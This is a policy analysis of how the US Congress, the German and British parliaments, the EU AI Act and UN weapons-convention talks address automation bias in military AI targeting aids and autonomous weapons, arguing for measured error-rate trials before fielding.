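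Elissa Slotkin's bill bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but lets the defense secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. One condition is that the system makes no more errors than trained people doing similar work. This is a sensible test for a weapon that acts alone, but it would be a poor one for a decision aid, because people and software can do worse together than either does separately. Suppose a detector and an analyst would each find 84 of 100 tanks working alone, so the detector passes the test. If the analyst then checks only the areas the detector marks, and recognises 84 percent of the tanks there, together they find about 71.

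Kirsten Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs would direct reviewers to cases where the software reports low confidence. It might have helped at Minab, where the databases had reportedly marked some old records for review. If a target based on such a record counted as an uncertain output, somebody would have had to check the site again before the strike. But the rule does not address confident errors, such as a detector labeling a water tanker a "launcher" with 98 percent confidence.

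Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), is mainly about autonomous weapons, as its official title shows. Its training rules might still be a useful model for decision aids, though training reduced commission errors but not omission errors among Skitka's students. The requirement to keep records of targeting decisions has a more certain benefit, because investigators need those records to find out whether an analyst saw a warning and how long she spent on a target.

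Chris Coons and Jack Reed include an exemption that can cover a weapon the defense secretary judges "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided that people supervise it continuously and that Congress is notified and does not object. The exemption relies on supervisors noticing failures, but people who watched a consistently reliable system in the 1993 complacency experiment noticed only about a third of its failures. A better version would require evidence that supervisors of the specific weapon notice when it fails.

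Just Security finds that none of the bills explains how training should address automation bias, and that few would require reports on failures in how people and machines work together. The bills also don't address the pace of operations, so an army could follow every rule on training and accountability and still give each reviewer 72 seconds per decision.

### What the two defence bills would require

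The NDAA for fiscal 2027 includes parts of these proposals. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee followed on 10 June.

Section 1647 of the Senate bill draws heavily on the bill by Coons and Reed, and applies to autonomous weapons and to AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which means supervising or stopping the use of force, following the law and understanding the setting in which the weapon operates. Officials would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own requirements for human judgment. They would review systems at the design stage and again before fielding, and testers would try them in realistic conditions. A central repository would collect reports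 of failures.

The Senate bill also requires training in how to question, override or disengage an AI system's output. This is the bill's most direct measure against over-reliance, though it would probably reduce commission errors more than omission errors.

The bill bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons and restricts its use for surveillance inside the United States. It also adopts Slotkin's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and drops the waiver. But according to Arms Control Today, the bill largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them and of AI. Section 1653 would add regulations to ensure an accountable chain of command for every use of force. These regulations would establish who is responsible for an approval, but not how carefully that person considered it.

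The House bill imposes fewer detailed duties but covers decision aids more clearly. Section 1524, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The covered uses quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine include operational planning, developing targets and choosing weapons for them, all of which Maven does. The new directive would need rules on testing, training, human intervention and audit trails.

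However, section 1524 leaves the Pentagon to write those rules. The Pentagon could require a trial with planted errors or only a slide presentation and a signature, and it could include a generous waiver. If it has already finished the revision that President Trump ordered in June, it would have to revise the directive again, adding requirements that work against his instruction to remove barriers.

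Another proposal from Jacobs, section 1502, would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The definition of an incident would determine what this programme and the Senate's repository record. After a strike like the one on Minab, where people had supplied the false record, an officer might conclude that there was nothing to report. To catch over-reliance, the definition has to include cases in which the software worked as designed but its users expected it to do more.

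The House bill would also start a trial of technology for proving who authorised an action. The technology would help expose forged approvals and orders that nobody gave, but it would not show whether the person who approved an action had watched the video first.

The strongest compromise would combine the House's coverage of decision aids with the Senate's practice of putting duties directly into law. It would also require the Pentagon to measure how many wrong recommendations trained users accept and how many valid ones they reject, before fielding a targeting aid and after each major update, and to report both figures to the defence committees. The published descriptions of the two bills do not mention such a requirement. Congress would not have to set a pass mark, since officials who fielded a system with bad results would have to defend that decision to committee members who had seen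 the figures.

### Two objections to legislation

Statutes are hard to repeal, even when they turn out to be bad. William Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning calls for legislative oversight. But he warned that controls could constrain the technology unnecessarily, lead to missed opportunities, and be hard to loosen promptly as systems improved. If Congress required two people to spend three minutes each reviewing every target nomination, the rule might be wise for a detector that is wrong one time in ten but wasteful for one that is wrong one time in 10,000, and changing it could take a year or more.

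This is a strong argument against putting a fixed procedure into law, but a much weaker one against requiring measurement, because the results would show when an officer could safely relax a check. Congress could also make detailed rules expire after three years unless it voted to renew them. That would fit Michael's expectation that policy on autonomy will change more often than before.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute gave the magazine a reason to accept some loss of speed. In ordinary planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. When software does more of the planning, some of those checks disappear, and it is almost impossible to see how the software reached its answer. If he is right, a new testing rule would partly replace the checks that automation has removed.

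The other objection is about who should set the limits. Slotkin told the May hearing that a private company should not decide the rules and that Congress should provide "left and right limits", Military Times reports. Her argument supports the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was choosing which lawful missions its model could be used for. It also implies that Congress has a duty to act, because if there is little law on military AI, officials and suppliers set the limits through negotiation.

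Contract negotiations have already produced inconsistent rules. The White House chief of staff reportedly overruled the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Cipher Brief reports that the revised contract dropped the disputed phrase "any lawful use" and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on data about Americans. A citizen's protection from surveillance should not depend on which agency signed which contract. A statute would apply to every supplier, including those willing to sell without limits on use.

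### The defence bill in early December 2026

None of the four NDAA sections was law by 4 December 2026. Negotiators from the two chambers were still settling a compromise and had not published its text. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a vote on a large package to keep the government funded beyond 11 December. The package might include the NDAA, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Thune said that the defence bill was far enough along to pass if it was attached to other legislation, though Democrats still wanted limits on money for the Iran war.

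He also said the text would have to come out that weekend to allow votes the following week. Members would then have a few days to read the defence bill and everything else in the package, and could easily miss that negotiators had changed "shall test" to "may test" in one clause or added a waiver to another.

If the negotiations fail, all of these proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because any bill not passed by then expires. The senators' six separate bills would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

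### A new command and a new majority

The next Congress will also have to decide how much independence to give a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. It is meant to bring together and improve the military's drone operations. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct operations, and each armed service would set up its own component.

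A memo of 3 December set a goal of establishing the command by October 2027 and having a candidate to lead it ready for the president to nominate by early January. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the Pentagon also wants Congress to give the command "acquisition and service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy equipment as well as use it. Operators could then be involved early in a system's design, which Ding's history of military software accidents suggests would prevent many faults. But one headquarters could also end up choosing a system, fielding it and judging whether it works. Congress could grant the buying powers on condition that somebody outside the command runs the trials.

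Congress will have some leverage, because the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November and will take control on 3 January, probably before the Senate considers a nominee. Reed, who wrote one of the six AI bills with Coons, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith of Washington the House Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Slotkin, now the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned Michael in May, would be in line to chair that subcommittee.

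The new committee chairs will choose hearing topics and control most subpoenas. They could demand the Minab report, the list of requirements the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and any trial results for Maven. Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, though much of it may focus on contracts and the Iran war. *Questions for Congress*, by Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), sets out what members should ask officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

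Passing new laws will be harder than asking questions. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. By 12 November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats, and they and their independent allies held at least 55 in the Senate. A rule on testing decision aids would need either the president's signature or dozens of Republican votes. Ernst's questions and Cotton's bill suggest that some Republicans share the concern, but neither of them has committed to making the Pentagon count how often its analysts approve a wrong target.

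## Parliaments and international commitments outside the United States

In Germany, a parliamentary committee votes on large defence contracts before the ministry signs them. The British Parliament has no such vote, and its main inquiry into AI weapons made recommendations that ministers were free to reject. The European Union has a detailed law on AI, but it exempts military systems. International texts on military AI mention automation bias by name, but none legally requires governments to address it.

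### Germany's vote before signature

The German defence ministry must submit any contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The committee can refuse approval, delay the decision or attach conditions. Procurement is a good time to intervene. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes it as the phase in which officials specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance.

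In February 2026 the committee approved the first orders for attack drones from two German companies, Helsing and Stark, together worth more than €500 million. The drones are loitering munitions, which fly over an area before diving into a target. Helsing says that its model uses AI to keep working under jamming, and that a person stays in charge of critical decisions. While the ministry still needed the committee's approval, a member who doubted this could have asked how often operators in trials had confirmed the wrong vehicle.

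The committee can also delay a weapon for more than a year. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming the Heron TP drones that Germany was leasing from Israel. The committee approved the missiles only in April 2022. The dispute was about whether Germany should have armed drones at all, so it is better evidence of the committee's power than of its skill at judging test results.

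Its members are budget specialists with many contracts to review. On one day in December 2025 they approved about 30, worth some €50 billion. An eight-hour session would have allowed about 16 minutes for each, although members receive the papers beforehand. The price threshold for requiring a vote also suits tanks better than software. Neither a €20 million targeting screen nor a cheap update that changed how the drones recognise vehicles would need a vote.

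### Britain's inquiry and internal rules

British ministers need Parliament's consent to the defence budget as a whole, but not to individual contracts. Parliamentary committees can choose what to investigate, and a House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 investigating AI in weapon systems. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December.

Witnesses had cited automation bias as one reason a human in the loop may not amount to human control. The committee wanted human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, from design to use. It also asked the government to adopt a working definition of such weapons, rule out AI in nuclear command and control, and reform a procurement system that the committee found lacked expertise in software and data.

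In its reply of February 2024, the government agreed with many of the committee's aims but declined to adopt a definition, because a national one might soon be out of date or weaken its position in international talks. Without a definition, Parliament finds it harder to tell which systems a ministerial promise covers. The government could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons, and members would have no agreed test for checking the claim.

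The Ministry of Defence published more detailed rules in November 2024, in a directive on dependable AI known as JSP 936. They apply to AI across defence, including both weapons and decision aids. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is usually read as not covering decision aids. Under JSP 936, each defence organisation has to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams have to assess ethical risks. The directive provides for review before fielding, but the ministry conducts the review itself and can rewrite the directive without a vote in Parliament.

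The House of Commons Defence Committee also pressed for speed in its January 2025 report on building up AI skills and industry for defence. Its main worry was that the Ministry of Defence was adopting AI too slowly.

British forces tried out Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its backers presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so double the army's lethality. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2026 that it was still a prototype, so members of Parliament could still question it before the army gives it to more units. A committee could ask, for example, how many wrong target nominations its users approved during the exercise.

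### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's stated reasons are that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons.

The exclusion is striking because the act addresses automation bias by name. Its rules on human oversight require suppliers of high-risk civilian systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan, to help users stay aware of it. A bank clerk would therefore have a legal protection against over-reliance that an analyst choosing targets would not. The act does cover military products put to civilian use, so a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force has to comply for the sale to the police.

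The EU AI Act excludes military systems, leaving them to national parliaments, whose powers vary greatly. German members can vote on large contracts, while members elsewhere may only be able to vote on the yearly budget and submit written questions. A parliament could copy the act's clause on automation bias into its own defence law. But the clause requires awareness of the bias, which may not prevent errors. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator after a false fire warning already knew they should check for other signs of fire. A defence law would do better to require a measured error rate.

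### The Political Declaration's training clause

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding commitments. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Britain and Germany are among them. Under one clause, personnel who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

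This clause is more useful to a parliament than most texts on autonomous weapons because it covers military AI in general, including targeting screens. It also applies to the people who approve the use of a system, which would include both the analyst who nominates a target and the commander who receives the nomination.

However, a minister could satisfy it by telling a committee that every analyst had completed a course. The doctors in Pakistan had completed one too, and wrong advice still misled them. Members would learn more by asking how many planted errors the analysts approved before and after the course.

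Human Rights Watch objects that the declaration and similar initiatives offer only abstract talk about "responsibility", which may obscure states' existing duties under international law. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place. Governments that believe the software prevents mistakes will not accept a moratorium, but they could support that belief with trial results. Human Rights Watch also argues that armed forces cannot use real attacks to learn how a system behaves, and that withdrawing a bad system later is not a sufficient safeguard.

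### Automation bias in the weapons-convention talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians and fighters indiscriminately. It has 128 states parties, which decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts met for 30 days in all to work out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain.

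In May 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as much as possible. By December, the wording was "prevent and mitigate". The change dropped detection, which requires a government to measure how its operators behave. A government could claim to be preventing the bias simply because it runs a training course.

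The December draft was more useful on timing. It listed what states should do "prior to potential deployment", including legal reviews, realistic simulations and training for operators and commanders. It also called for further review when a change to a system significantly affects how it identifies or engages targets. An armed force that fields a system before assessing its risks skips roughly these checks. However, the draft said only that states "should" carry them out, and it gave nobody outside the government a part in them.

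The experts adopted their final report in September 2026 after cutting the text late into the night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames the United States and Russia, among others, for weakening it. The final version drops references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of "design and development" matters because, according to Ding's evidence from military software accidents, faults are cheapest to fix at that stage. The list of cuts does not mention the clause on automation bias, and a United Nations transcript shows one delegation still supporting the clause at the final session. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the clause survived.

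The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons be limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would have reduced the need for anyone to spot an error. Other objects become military targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. The launcher in the earlier example would pass this test, but the warehouse beside it would not, even if soldiers had stored weapons there last week. If the warehouse had since become a clinic, a machine relying on last week's record would not be allowed to attack it.

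### Whether the agreed definition covers decision aids

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Maven does not meet this description when a commander has to approve each strike.

The boundary of a weapon system is less clear in a network. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. That would have excluded a military weather station whose data help a missile battery but are not needed for it to fire. The new wording is looser and depends on what a combination of components can do, so software that only analyses data might count as part of a weapon system because it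 could supply information to one. Sari thinks such software might then need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, but he doubts that the drafters clearly intended this.

Suppose the detector that labels a vehicle "launcher" sends the label to an analyst's screen and to a drone that can attack without further approval. On Sari's reading, the detector could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it is linked to the drone. If the army disconnects the drone, the detector becomes an ordinary decision aid again, although the label on the analyst's screen is just as likely to be wrong.

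### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

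The decision went against the wishes of most governments. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block an agreement. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

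Russia had set out its case at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The first point is correct, but existing law does not specify how many errors an army's operators may miss before a system is unfit to field. Austria responded to the general satisfaction by saying that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

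Press accounts differ on whether Germany and France supported binding rules. WGCU lists both among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for such rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists them with Britain among the powers that opposed a new binding law. The two countries may have supported a treaty in principle but resisted a mandate to negotiate one immediately. Members of the Bundestag could ask their government which account is right.

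Whether parliaments get a vote also depends on an agreement's legal form. A binding protocol would normally need the Bundestag's approval, and the House of Commons could block its ratification. Governments can adopt guidelines without the approval of either. Even if the experts agree on a protocol in 2028, armed forces will have updated their targeting software many times before states ratify it.

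### Which arrangements come before fielding

| Arrangement | When it applies | Can legislators use it to stop fielding? | Does it cover decision aids? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German contract approval | Before signature | Yes | Only in contracts above €25 million |
| British committee inquiry | Whenever a committee chooses | No | Yes, if the committee chooses |
| British rules on dependable AI | Before fielding and during use | No, the ministry applies them | Yes |
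| EU AI Act | Not at all for purely military systems | No | Only in civilian use |
| Political Declaration | Training before and during use | No | Yes |
| December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons | Reviews and tests before deployment | No, it is not binding | Mostly not |

Only the German arrangement gives legislators a veto before fielding, and it was designed to control spending. The committee could also use it to test for automation bias, by approving a small first batch of an AI-enabled system and releasing the rest of the money after a trial with planted errors. Members could cite the Political Declaration when asking for a trial, because Germany has already accepted that its personnel need training against automation bias, and a trial would show whether the training works. The trial described earlier takes each analyst about two working days and could run while the factory builds the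 second batch, which would help answer the ministry if it fairly objected that troops need the equipment soon.
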